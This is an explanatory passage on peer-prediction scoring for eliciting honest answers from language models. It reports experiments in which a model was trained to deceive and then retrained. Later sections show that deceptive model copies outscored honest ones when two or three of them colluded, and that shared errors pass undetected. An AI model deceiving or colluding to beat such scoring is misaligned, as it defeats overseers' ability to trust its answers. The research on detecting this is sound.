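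Honest, informative answers score best when the respondents and the expert share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, and the expert reports its probabilities honestly. Under these conditions, no respondent can expect to gain by lying or withholding information if everyone else is honest, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is still approximately the best policy when beliefs differ, provided there are many varied respondents and experts from the same population. Honest answers can still be false, though, because respondents are only reporting what they believe.

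Qiu and colleagues tested the method on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they used only to check the results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert was about 60 times smaller. Retraining it on answers chosen by a 7-billion-parameter judge model worked less well.

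The results varied greatly by subject. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They also depended on the size of the expert. The next table shows how scores for individual answers correlated with correctness, for respondents with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
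|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because each answer is either right or wrong. Peer prediction did better with small experts, and the model judge did better when it was large. This could make peer prediction useful for the newest models, which have no stronger model to judge them, though Qiu and colleagues tested much older ones. They suggest that a strong expert can predict most answers by itself, so seeing another answer makes little difference. That could explain correlations near zero, but not why the largest expert tended to give wrong answers higher scores.

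### When respondents share an error

The guarantee of honesty covers a respondent who lies alone, but not a group that lies together. Qiu and colleagues tested this with four copies of one model, telling some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, but the results were mixed with three.

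Respondents who honestly share a mistake cause the same problem. Suppose the question is whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and eight of the ten other respondents wrongly believe it is Sydney. The expert starts by giving each answer a 50 percent probability. After seeing one respondent's answer, it raises the probability that another respondent will give the same answer to 70 percent. "Sydney" then earns 0.34 from each of the eight and loses 0.51 on each of the other two, for an average of 0.17. "Canberra", the correct answer, averages −0.34. If all ten say "Sydney", that answer averages 0.34 and the mistake can't be detected from the scores.

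Language models share errors, as the graders on HealthBench did, so estimating raters' error rates from their agreement fails. A single model can also pass every consistency check if it applies the same false belief everywhere.

To find such errors, researchers need some questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on these questions and using the one that works best. But the questions have to resemble those that nobody can mark, because an expert that did well on mathematics could still reward wrong answers in general knowledge.
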